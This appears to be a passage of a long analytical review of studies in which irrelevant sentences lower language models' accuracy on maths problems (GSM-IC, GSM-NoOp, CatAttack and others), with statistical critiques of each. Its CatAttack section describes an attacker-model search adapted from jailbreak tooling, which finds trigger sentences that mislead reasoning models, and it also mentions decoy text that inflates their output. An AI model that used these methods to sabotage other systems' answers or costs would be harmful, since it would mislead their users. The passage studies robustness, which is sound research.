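| text-davinci-003, chain of thought | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9.0 |
| text-davinci-003, least-to-most | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5.0 |

The first column probably overstates the models' accuracy. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved only 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems. It scored 95.0% here because the 100 problems were ones that some method had already solved. A few of those solutions may have been lucky, and any small change to the wording could have led to a wrong answer. Testing a harmless rewording of each problem would have shown how many, but the comparison is only with the original text. Some of the 22.6-point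 drop may therefore be due to the change in wording rather than to the irrelevance of the added facts.

The macro figure of 6.0%, which is far lower than the micro figure, depends heavily on the number of variants per problem. Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 2% of inputs at random, whatever the added sentence. The chance that it gets all 40 variants of a problem right is 0.98^40, or about 0.45, so its macro accuracy would be about 45% even though its micro accuracy would be 98%. With 400 variants per problem, the same model's macro accuracy would be about 0.03%.

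In Shi and colleagues' breakdown, code-davinci-002 with chain-of-thought prompting had a macro accuracy of 11.0% on the variants with in-range numbers and 19.0% on those with out-of-range numbers. Both figures are higher than the overall 6.0% because each group has fewer variants of each problem on which the model can fail.

The 6.0% is much higher than independent errors would produce. If each variant independently had a 72.4% chance of a correct answer, the chance of 40 correct answers in a row would be 0.724^40, or about one in 400,000. The model would be expected to solve practically none of the 100 problems consistently, but it solved six. With least-to-most prompting, independent errors would leave about 0.004% of problems always solved, compared with the actual 18%. When the model answered each variant 20 times and the most common answer was used, least-to-most prompting reached a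 micro accuracy of 93.4%. Independent errors would then give a macro accuracy of 6.5%, but the actual figure was 45%.

The errors therefore cluster in particular problems. Some problems must be more resistant to the added sentences than others, perhaps because they are easier or because their wording leaves less room for confusion. Differences between the added sentences can't explain the clustering by themselves. If some sentences caused errors in every problem and others in none, almost every problem would receive some of the harmful ones and show errors.

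The damage was still widespread. The model failed on 27.6% of the 4,000 variants, or about 1,100, and the five problems it couldn't solve in the first place account for at most 200 or so of those failures. Excluding the six problems it always solved, it got an average of about 12 of each problem's 40 variants wrong.

The two scores can also rank methods differently. Least-to-most prompting had nearly the same micro accuracy with both models, 77.5% and 76.3%, but its macro accuracy was 18% with code-davinci-002 and 5% with text-davinci-003. The newer model's mistakes were spread over more problems, so there were fewer that it answered correctly whichever irrelevant sentence was added.

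### Which sentences do the most harm?

On-topic sentences were the most damaging. The table shows micro accuracy in per cent for chain-of-thought prompting.

| Property of the added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Off-topic | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Person connected to a character | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Unconnected person | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| In-range number | 70.2 | 67.2 |
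| Out-of-range number | 74.6 | 69.6 |

The topic of the added sentence made a difference of 17.6 points for one model and 9.6 for the other. Shi and colleagues' choice of base problems can't have caused this difference, because both kinds of sentence went into the same 100 problems. The choice of person mattered only for code-davinci-002, and the size of the number mattered little for either model.

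This resembles what Jia and Liang found with AddSent, whose distractors worked because they looked like the sentence that answers the question. A number in a sentence about soap or tickets is easier to mistake for part of the calculation than somebody's shoe size. The weak effect of number size is more surprising, because a shoe size of 5,000 should have been easier to dismiss than one of 7 if the models had been checking whether each quantity made sense in the story.

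GSM-IC meets some of the conditions for a diagnostic copy-paste attack. Its sentences are readable and preserve the answer, and the off-topic templates fit almost any problem. But Shi and colleagues give results for groups of sentences rather than for each template, so we don't know whether any single sentence misleads a model reliably. They also scored answers only as right or wrong, without recording how often the wrong answer was one that a "use every number" rule would produce. (They tested several remedies too, such as telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information, which recovered about five of the lost points for chain-of-thought prompting.)

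### Remarks about the things being counted

The distractors in GSM-IC usually concern another person or another subject. Mirzadeh and colleagues used distractors more closely related to the calculation. They first created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. They then added remarks that seem relevant but don't change the answer, and called the altered set GSM-NoOp, after the computing term "no-op", an instruction that does nothing.

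In one well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The problem also includes the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted these five kiwis and answered 185.

Another problem lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct total is $291. The strongest model tested, o1-preview, took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

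The next table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the paper's 25 models. The middle column is the fairest baseline because its problems also have new names and numbers but no irrelevant remark. GSM-IC has no such baseline.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
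| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Models with nearly equal scores on ordinary problems differed greatly once irrelevant remarks were added. GPT-4o lost 31.8 points and o1-preview lost 15.3, although GPT-4o had started slightly ahead. A model's score on ordinary problems is therefore a poor predictor of how much an irrelevant remark will lower its accuracy.

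A few of the paper's figures for smaller models look unreliable. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on the original problems but identical scores on both altered sets, down to the standard deviation. The same is true of two versions of Gemma-7b. Desi Ivanova and colleagues also argue that several of the paper's findings are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that, on their critics' assumptions, the small differences between the first two columns would not be significant. That dispute doesn't affect the much larger drops in the last column.

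### Worked examples of the same question

The prompts in these tests contained eight solved problems from GSM8K. Mirzadeh and colleagues then replaced these with eight solved versions of the question the model had to answer. These versions used different numbers and left out the irrelevant remark. For the kiwi problem, the model would see eight solutions that add Friday's kiwis, Saturday's kiwis and twice Friday's, and would then need to repeat that calculation.

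This made no difference beyond normal variation for one group of models. Other models, including some that do much worse on ordinary problems, improved considerably. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this notable but don't explain it. They also tried eight solved examples from GSM-NoOp itself, each showing how to ignore an irrelevant remark. Llama3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In GSM-IC, by contrast, a single worked example with an irrelevant sentence had raised code-davinci-002's accuracy by about four points.

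Mirzadeh and colleagues claim that irrelevant facts change models' answers because models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, and because they "convert statements to operations without truly understanding their meaning". Their example is that models often treat "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context.

The experiment with eight versions of the same question is better evidence that models turn statements into arithmetic than that they simply copy the solutions they are shown. A model that only copied those solutions would have answered 190. To reach 185, it has to use the remark about the five small kiwis, depart from all eight solutions and subtract the five. It could be following a rule that turns each statement into arithmetic, or it could treat the remark as relevant, as some human readers might, because nobody would mention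 the small kiwis unless they mattered.

Changing the irrelevant remark would test the rule. If models respond to the word "smaller", then "five of them were a bit larger than average" should make them add five or leave the total unchanged. If they subtract any group the problem singles out, then "five of them had stickers on" should also produce 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues support their claim with accuracy figures and sample answers, but they don't count how many wrong answers match the operation the rule predicts.

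Some of the remarks are also more ambiguous than the one about kiwis. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, since a donation doesn't change what the shopper paid. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39, a reading that the word "if" arguably supports.

### Adding more than one distractor

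In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later varied the number of irrelevant facts, using problems generated from graphs. Each point in a graph is a quantity, and each link shows how to calculate one quantity from another. A program chooses a chain of calculations that leads to the answer, then adds quantities outside that chain and turns everything into sentences.

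In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 supermarkets of one brand. The Science Park has one more market of another brand, so it has 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as that, or 16. Two irrelevant sentences give the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and a formula for the number of seafood shops. No step in the calculation uses either, so the problem's construction guarantees that they don't affect the answer. This is a stronger guarantee than a reader's judgement that the sentences are irrelevant, but the problems read like puzzles. They use arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the official answer to this one is 1.

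Yang and colleagues tested six models, including Grok-3-Beta and GPT-4.1, on problems with 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with no mistake at any step fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 26% to 2%.

These scores require every step to be right, so a model that calculated an unnecessary quantity would lose credit even if its final answer was correct. Final-answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high. The large drops were therefore due to irrelevant calculations more often than to wrong final answers.

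Longer problems seemed to suffer more. Yang and colleagues fitted the error rate E with

E ∝ m^δ

where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means greater sensitivity. For Grok-3-Beta, they give a δ of about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value doesn't fit the step scores above. Going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, and an error rate that starts at 57% can't rise that far. The actual increase from 57% to 81% corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. Either the formula describes some other measure of error or it fits poorly, so it gives little support to the claim about longer problems.

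A smaller test used more natural problems. For *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, researchers wrote 60 problems with distractors by hand. Each distractor contained one number and fitted the story. Accuracy dropped significantly for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as the number of distractors grew, and beyond two distractors DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell more. Sixty problems are too few to measure these effects precisely.

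### Distractors written by language models

Writing distractors by hand is slow, so some researchers now have language models do it. In *DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) created 3,685 altered problems in Bangla this way, averaging 2.7 distractors each. They used GPT-4.1 to check that the answers had not changed, and then a native speaker with mathematical training reviewed every problem.

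They used three kinds of distractor. In a problem about how many mangoes Rina has left, for instance, the three might be:

- a number for someone else ("Her cousin has 12 mangoes")
- another property of the same objects ("Each mango weighs 200 grams")
- an event with no effect ("She thought about buying 6 more but didn't").

Distractors that gave numbers for someone else caused the most errors. Depending on the type of model, error rates were 46% to 94% with these distractors, 24% to 81% with distractors about other properties, and 27% to 86% with distractors about events that had no effect. As in GSM-IC, the most disruptive distractors were those that looked most like the facts needed for the calculation.

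Al Nazi and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on two sets of problems. In the worst result, irrelevant facts cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. On the other, the accuracy of Gemma 3 (12 billion) fell from 76.8% to 54.3%. The reasoning model Qwen 3 (8 billion) did better but still fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, while its average output grew from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens. The researchers capped output at 7,168 tokens, so some of Qwen 3's failures may be solutions that were cut off before they finished.

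Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, automated the checking as well. GPT-3.5-turbo adds an irrelevant condition to a GSM8K problem. Further prompts check whether the condition introduces a new quantity, makes the problem harder, and fits the story without changing the solution or being obviously irrelevant. If a check fails, the explanation goes back to the model, which tries again. One finished problem is to find the number of slices in two large pizzas and two small ones, and its irrelevant condition is that a medium pizza has 12 slices.

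These distractors lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 62.00% to 40.24%. Another automatically generated set lowered it by only 5.75 points, and the researchers take the larger drop as a sign of better distractors. This holds only if the correct answers stay the same, because an added condition that changes the correct answer also lowers the score.

The automatic checks caught some bad conditions. In one problem, Betty needs $5 more for a wallet, and the added condition says her grandparents give her an extra $2, which changes the answer to $3. But they also made mistakes. The explanation for rejecting a problem about lottery tickets mentions a three-digit serial number that appears nowhere in the problem. The method deliberately omits a separate check of the solutions, so an unknown part of the 21.8-point drop may come from faulty problems. Al Nazi and colleagues' results are more trustworthy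 because they included human review.

### What about current models?

Two brief searches found no GSM-IC or GSM-NoOp score for any current frontier model. The newest GSM-NoOp score they found was o1-preview's 77.4%, from 2024. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview suggests that they may also have become harder to distract, but this needs to be tested.

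The closest recent evidence comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which reports average scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with and without task-irrelevant context. The largest change was a fall of 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. At every other setting, the score changed by 0.6 points or less. These are averages, and it isn't clear that the tasks included maths problems or that the added text resembled the remark about small kiwis.

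Average accuracy can also stay steady while many answers change, as noted in the paper's full title, because new errors and new successes cancel out. Macro accuracy would reveal some of these changes, but it would also count random errors. A better test would also run each original problem several times to measure how often the model's answer changes without any added text.

A test of current models would need new problems. Shi et al. and Mirzadeh et al. published their data, and the kiwi example is well known, so a model could answer 190 because that problem was in its training data.

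## Do unrelated sentences mislead models trained to reason at length?

The distractors in GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp mostly resemble part of a maths problem. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) instead tested sentences unrelated to the problem, such as "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It reports that three such sentences raised DeepSeek R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%.

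The 4.5% figure counts a problem as wrong if R1 failed with any of the three added sentences. R1 is more likely to fail at least once in three tries than in one, even without any added text, so chance could account for much of the rise. Individually, the sentences had small effects, and the one about cats apparently had none on R1.

### How CatAttack finds its sentences

The method, CatAttack, adapts a program for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training. It needs only a model's answers, whereas the search by Wallace and colleagues needs gradients from inside the model. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so most of the search uses a proxy from the same company, DeepSeek V3, which is weaker and doesn't reason at length.

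1. The researchers sampled 2,000 maths problems and kept the 1,618 that V3 solved.
2. An attacker model, GPT-4o, receives a problem, its correct answer and a record of earlier attempts. It proposes words to put before or after the problem, checks whether they change its meaning, and revises them.
3. V3 answers the altered problem.
4. A judge model compares V3's answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, the attacker tries again, up to 20 times. V3 eventually gave a wrong answer to 574 of the problems (35%).
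5. R1 answers those 574 altered problems. It got 114 of them wrong (20%).
6. People read the altered problems that R1 got wrong and solved them independently. About 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those.

The last step leaves about 55 real errors, roughly half of the apparent successes on R1. The attacker was supposed to catch changes of meaning itself, but 40% of the problems that reached the human reviewers had changed in meaning. The share among all the attacker's proposals was probably lower, because a changed problem is more likely to get an answer that looks wrong. Even so, the 40% figure is a reason to distrust datasets in which only a language model has checked the distractors.

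Some of the successes on V3 may also be luck. If V3 had a 2% chance of a mistake on each slightly different version of a problem, it would make at least one mistake in 20 tries on 33% of the problems (1 − 0.98^20). Mistakes tend to cluster in hard problems, so the average would have to be somewhat higher than 2% to reach 35%. That is plausible for a model that had already failed on 19% of the original sample. Testing V3 on 20 harmless rewordings of each problem would have settled the question, but Rajeev and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report how often R1 solved the unaltered versions of the 574 problems.

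From the confirmed errors, they picked three additions that would fit any problem:

- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

These sentences are much closer to ordinary English than "zoning tapping fiennes". They are universal in that the same words go on every problem, but CatAttack's search did not optimise them for that, whereas Wallace and colleagues' program did optimise its triggers that way. CatAttack tries to break one problem at a time, and people then choose the additions that don't depend on the problem. The third sentence also resembles a sample addition in the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, "The answer is 4, right?"

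### Is the threefold rise in errors real?

Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They used 225 new problems from nine collections, so any luck in the search would not carry over to them.

The table gives the error rates. The paper reports R1's normal error rate, the two rates for "any of the three" and the multiples in brackets. The other percentages are calculated from these, assuming the paper lists its results in the same order as its example sentences.

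| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Advice on saving | 2.6% (1.7 times) | 5.5% (1.94 times) |
| Cat trivia | 1.5% (1.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Suggested number | 3.0% (2.0 times) | 3.5% (1.24 times) |
| Wrong with any of the three | 4.5% (3.0 times) | 8.0% (2.83 times) |
| Expected from three independent tries with nothing added | 4.4% | 8.2% |

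The last row shows what would happen if each model simply answered every original problem three times. For R1, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 0.044

so the headline figure of 4.5% is almost exactly what three independent tries would produce without any distractor. The distilled model did slightly better than that.

The sentences may still have had an effect. The 4.4% is the most that three tries at an average error rate of 1.5% could produce by chance. If R1 failed on the same few problems every time, three tries would still give only 1.5%. Errors clustered in particular problems in GSM-IC and probably do here too. If so, chance explains only part of the rise.

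The calculation also assumes that 1.5% is R1's average error rate per answer. The paper describes it as "calculated over 10 runs per query", which could instead mean the share of problems that R1 got wrong at least once in ten runs. The rise would then be real, because three tries with the sentences would have produced more failures than ten without them. An average seems more likely, because the distilled model's normal rate works out to 6.4 problems out of 225, and a count of problems would be a whole number.

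The rates for single sentences are a fairer guide because they compare one try with one try, but they depend on very few problems. All the rates with an added sentence are close to whole numbers of problems out of 200, so the researchers may have scored 200 problems rather than 225. If so, R1 failed on about three problems without an added sentence, five with the advice on saving, three with the cat trivia and six with the suggested number.

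Differences this small could easily be luck. Across both models and all three sentences, though, they imply about 39 failures, compared with 26 expected at the normal rates, which suggests a modest real effect. Almost none of it comes from the cat sentence, which accounts for about ten failures where nine would be normal.

In the first version's results, no single sentence more than doubled either model's error rate, although Rajeev and colleagues write in the abstract that adding the cat sentence to any problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The overall rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is an increase of 200%, but the abstract gives it as more than 300%.

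Press reports added to the confusion. heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* attributes the overall rise to using all three sentences, which sounds as if they appeared together. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* says that one ordinary sentence can sharply increase a model's mistakes, and mentions a tenfold rise in R1's error rate on some kinds of problem. Each of the nine collections contributed only about 25 problems, so one or two extra failures can produce a large multiple.

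A later version of the study may have stronger evidence. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary hosted by Weights & Biases, a maker of software for AI developers, the researchers added the sentences to 1,000 GSM8K problems and some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. Three tries can at most triple an error rate, so the repeated tries could not explain an eightfold rise.

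But the summary doesn't include the error rates or how the researchers combined the results. *CatAttack*, the public code from Collinear AI, where several of the researchers work, tests each sentence six times by default. If a failure in any of the 18 runs for the three sentences counted, chance alone could multiply the error rate by up to 18. The code's description defines success as the factor by which the error rate rises, but doesn't specify how to combine results from several sentences.

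### A comparison with neutral phrases

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) shows how to make this comparison fairly. The system in the paper answered questions by choosing operations such as "next", "last" and "min". The researchers measured how much each word in a question contributed to that choice, then wrote phrases that contained influential words but added no content. One phrase used "not", which pushed the system towards those three operations.

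Four of these phrases together lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases written from words that had little influence on the system together lowered it only to 27.1%. If both results count a question as wrong when any one of the phrases leads to an error, repeated tries and general disruption account for about six percentage points of the loss, and the influential words account for most of the remaining 24.

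An equivalent control for CatAttack would use three bland sentences that nobody selected for causing errors, such as "The library closes at six on Fridays". If R1 failed on 4.5% of problems with at least one of them, CatAttack's sentences would be no more misleading than other unrelated text. A failure rate of 2% would mean the search had found sentences that are more misleading than usual. Asking R1 each original problem three times would separate the effect of extra text from the effect of extra tries.

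### What do the wrong answers look like?

The examples in the paper suggest that the three sentences cause errors in different ways. In one example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and takes ten months to earn the money back. Her monthly revenue must be 25,000 / 10 + 1,500 = $4,000. When the advice on saving was added to the problem, V3 answered $4,625.

That is the revenue Kim would need if she saved 20% of her monthly profit and used only the rest to recover her costs:

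2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500 = 4,625

V3 presumably treated the advice as a condition of the problem, which is the same kind of error as subtracting the five small kiwis in GSM-NoOp. The advice is somewhat related to a problem about earnings, and it might do less harm in a geometry problem that doesn't involve them.

The suggested number misleads the model more directly. R1 correctly answered 61 when asked for the length of a side of a triangle. When "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" was added to the problem, R1 ran into contradictions, noted that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and answered 175. A person who was stuck might also use the suggested number.

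This is the only one of the three sentences that suggests a particular wrong answer. Rajeev and colleagues could have tested whether it pushes models toward that answer by counting how many of the wrong answers were 175 or close to it, but they don't report this. Another simple test would be to change the suggested number to 90 and see whether the wrong answers move toward 90.

The paper's other example of this kind contains a mistake. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper shows V3's answer for Bob's weight changing from 171.43 to 160 when someone suggests 175. But 160 is correct, since Jim then weighs 40 and 160 − 120 = 40, a quarter of 160, so the attack as printed corrected an error. The paper probably swapped the two answers, which would mean that the suggestion moved V3 from 160 towards 175.

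The cat sentence contains no number to use and no answer to copy. In the paper's example, someone flips a fair coin 12 times, the first two flips are heads, and the problem is to find the probability of at least ten heads. At least eight of the other ten flips must be heads, which can happen in 56 of 1,024 ways, or 7/128. With the cat sentence added, V3 answered 7/32, or 56/256, so it seems to have counted the favourable cases correctly but divided by the wrong power of two. Nothing in the cat sentence explains that error, and it could be an ordinary mistake on this run.

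When given the advice on saving, R1 can make a mistake that doesn't involve the advice or its 20% figure. On a problem about where a function stops rising or falling, R1 found the correct answer, 2 ≤ k < 5/2. With the advice added, it answered −1/2 < k < 5/2 because it dropped the requirement that the function be defined on the whole interval. One example can't show whether the added sentence caused this mistake or whether R1 sometimes makes it anyway.

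### Do the sentences make answers longer?

Rajeev and colleagues also measured how often a response to an altered problem was much longer than the response to the original. A longer response costs more and takes longer even if the answer is right. This part includes two OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, for which the first version gives no error rates.

| Model | More than 1.5 times as long | More than twice as long | More than four times as long |
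|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

In the triangle problem, R1's output grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420. In the problem about the function, it grew from 5,602 to 11,291.

These rates have no baseline either. A reasoning model writes a different chain of thought each time, so a second response to the same problem is often much longer or shorter than the first. Suppose that two-thirds of a model's responses to a problem are between 0.67 and 1.5 times the typical length, and that lengths follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for quantities that vary by multiples. A second response to the unaltered problem would then be more than 1.5 times as long as the first 24% of the time, more than twice as long 11% of the time, and more than four times as long 0.7% of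 the time.

Those invented figures are close to the real ones for o1, so ordinary variation could explain its results. The distilled model's responses grew too much to be explained by that amount of variation, although its response lengths may vary more. Counting the responses that shrank by the same factors would be one way to check. If the added sentences have no effect, about as many responses should shrink to less than half their original length as grow to more than double it. Rajeev and colleagues counted only the increases.

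Average lengths avoid this problem because shorter responses offset longer ones, and they suggest that some distractors do lengthen the output. Distractors increased Qwen 3's average output by about three-quarters on Al Nazi and colleagues' Bangla problems. Lee and colleagues found that their reasoning models also used more tokens when given distractors written for each question. Both sets of distractors were more closely related to the question than a remark about cats, and working out that a plausible fact is irrelevant takes some reasoning. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models often did calculations with irrelevant quantities before reaching an answer.

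An attacker who only wants to raise costs has more effective methods. Rajeev and colleagues cite one that hides harmless but laborious decoy problems in the text a model retrieves. It made models such as R1 and o1 write up to 46 times as much.

### Does longer reasoning make distraction worse?

A long chain of thought could help a model notice that a sentence is irrelevant, or it could give the model more opportunities to use that sentence. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested this using simple counting questions with distracting details. A question in this style might mention a fork and a spoon, add that there is a 40% chance the fork is made of steel, and ask how many pieces of cutlery there are.

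In the "controlled overthinking" setup, the researchers set how much a model should reason. In the "natural overthinking" setup, they set no amount and compared the model's shorter and longer answers.

Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all the questions correctly with little reasoning. In both setups, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. In a second counting task, its accuracy fell from near-perfect to about 80%.

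Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 was more stable when the researchers controlled the length, and its longer answers were only slightly less accurate when it chose the length itself. In another test, o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning, however many distractors there were, while R1's accuracy did not change significantly. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends this work to questions about images and summarizes it by saying that the decline "can arise reliably in the presence of distractors", which is true of Claude Opus 4 but not of every model.

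Lee and colleagues found a more consistent decline. They had each model answer every question five times, sorted the five answers by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. They did this with and without a hard negative, a distractor written for the particular question, on four sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Longer answers without a distractor | Longer answers with a distractor |
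|---|---|---|
| BBQ (questions that test for social bias) | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| BBEH-Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles) | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Musique (questions that combine several facts) | More accurate | Less accurate |
| TauBench-Retail (customer service for a shop) | More accurate | Less accurate |

The last two rows matter most, because longer answers there did better without a distractor but worse with one. On the first two sets of tasks, longer answers did worse even without a distractor, so those results are weaker evidence about distraction. With a distractor present, every model that Lee and colleagues tested this way did worse as its answers got longer.

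Sorting answers by length doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, however. Hard questions can't explain the difference, because all five answers are to the same question, but a model may write more because it has already gone wrong. If it treats a distractor as relevant, finds a contradiction and starts again, its answer will be long and likely to be wrong, and cutting its reasoning short would not necessarily have helped.

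Setting the length in advance deals with this objection. Claude Opus 4 still did worse with longer reasoning when the length was set, so the longer reasoning itself seems to have harmed it. For o3, the slight decline appeared only when the length was not set, as we would expect if confusion caused the long answers rather than the reverse. Lee and colleagues never set the length, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

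These results don't show that reasoning models are easier to distract than other models. On GSM-NoOp, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o, and reasoning models were also the most robust to Vishwanath and colleagues' medical remarks. However, the models compared differ in more than whether they reason. Comparing short and long answers from one model tests whether additional reasoning helps, and a model could benefit from a moderate amount but do worse with a very large amount. The counting questions were also so easy that Claude Opus 4 had little to gain from reasoning.

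### Are newer models still vulnerable to unrelated text?

The reasoning models in the CatAttack study date from 2024 and early 2025, and tests on later models give mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' retrieval tests, adding a random document barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro but seriously hurt the performance of DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. However, a whole document gives a model much more to misread than one sentence does.

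The newest models seem harder to distract. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, irrelevant context hardly changed the average scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though many individual answers may still have changed.

Testing CatAttack on a current model would take many more problems than the original study used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1.5% to 3% at the usual significance level, a study would need about 1,500 problems with the added sentence and another 1,500 without it. If a newer model normally fails on only 0.5% of the problems, detecting a doubling would take about 4,700 in each group. Harder problems would reduce these numbers, because a model that normally fails on a fifth of them has more borderline answers that an unrelated sentence could change.

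## Does a wrong answer after an insertion prove a learned shortcut?

A wrong answer after an insertion does not by itself prove a learned shortcut. Even when errors rise by more than chance would produce, there are several possible explanations, which predict different results.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The insertion changed the correct answer | Careful people also give the "wrong" answer, and defend it when they see the official one | People solve the altered problems without seeing the official answers |
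| The model reasonably assumed that everything it was told mattered | Errors use the inserted fact sensibly, and become rare when the text shows that nobody chose the fact for this question | The same fact in a setting where spare details are normal |
| Random variation | About as many errors with nothing added | Repeated runs and harmless rewordings of the original |
| A general cost of longer or noisier input | Any insertion of the same length does similar harm, and the wrong answers are scattered | Matched neutral insertions |
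| A learned shortcut | Errors follow a stated rule, including on new material | A wrong answer predicted in advance |

Researchers can also vary how closely the insertion resembles the question. In the problem about Maria's soap, they could add somebody's shoe size, then a neighbour's shampoo, then another kind of soap that Maria once bought. If extra text lowers accuracy just by being there, the resemblance shouldn't matter. But errors should increase with resemblance whether the model is using a shortcut or making a reasonable assumption, so this control can't distinguish between the two.

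### Random variation

Running the original problem several times measures random variation only if the model's answers can change between runs. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran most of their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a second run would normally give the same answer. Chance variation then comes from the wording of the problem, so harmless rewordings are the right baseline.

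Repeated attempts can also make a model look better than it is. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers to each GSM-IC problem, at least one was correct up to 99.7% of the time. A model with only a one-in-four chance of answering each problem correctly on each attempt would reach the same rate, since 1 − 0.75^20 = 0.997, so the result doesn't show that the model could nearly always ignore the distractor.

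Critics have pressed the point about chance hardest against the part of GSM-Symbolic that only changes names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Fifty versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that fails on one version will probably fail on others. They therefore fitted

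log odds of a correct answer = a + b·V + u

where V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and u is a separate adjustment for the difficulty of each of the 100 problems. The effect of the new names and numbers is b. It differed significantly from zero for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

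Desi Ivanova and colleagues had raised a similar objection in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they have a different idea of reasoning. They think a person should either solve every version of a problem with new names or fail every one, depending on whether they understand it, so variation between versions is itself a bad sign. They accept that people also make slips but assume, without testing it, that these are very rare on such simple problems.

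This dispute leaves the irrelevant remarks untouched, since Długosz and colleagues did not study them. A rough calculation shows that chance can't explain the largest drops. Suppose that all 50 versions of a problem stand or fall together, so that each score rests on only 100 independent problems. GPT-4o scored 94.9% without the remarks and 63.1% with them, and the standard error of the difference would be

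√(0.949 × 0.051 / 100 + 0.631 × 0.369 / 100) = 0.053

or 5.3 points. The actual drop of 31.8 points is six times that. For o1-preview, the drop of 15.3 points is about three times its standard error. CatAttack's threefold rise in R1's errors is a different matter, because three tries with nothing added could produce nearly all of it.

### The cost of any extra text

The off-topic sentences in GSM-IC, about things like shoe sizes, are close to neutral insertions. With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 lost about 14 points with an off-topic sentence and 32 with an on-topic one, so up to 14 of those 32 points could come from adding any sentence at all. The true share may be smaller, because a shoe size is also a number that a model could wrongly use.

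A neutral insertion should therefore match the distractor in its numbers as well as its length. Długosz and colleagues measure the load of numbers in a problem by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written in digits. The kiwi problem has 44 and 58, which gives 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. Adding a sentence containing 5,000 would more than double this, whatever the sentence was about.

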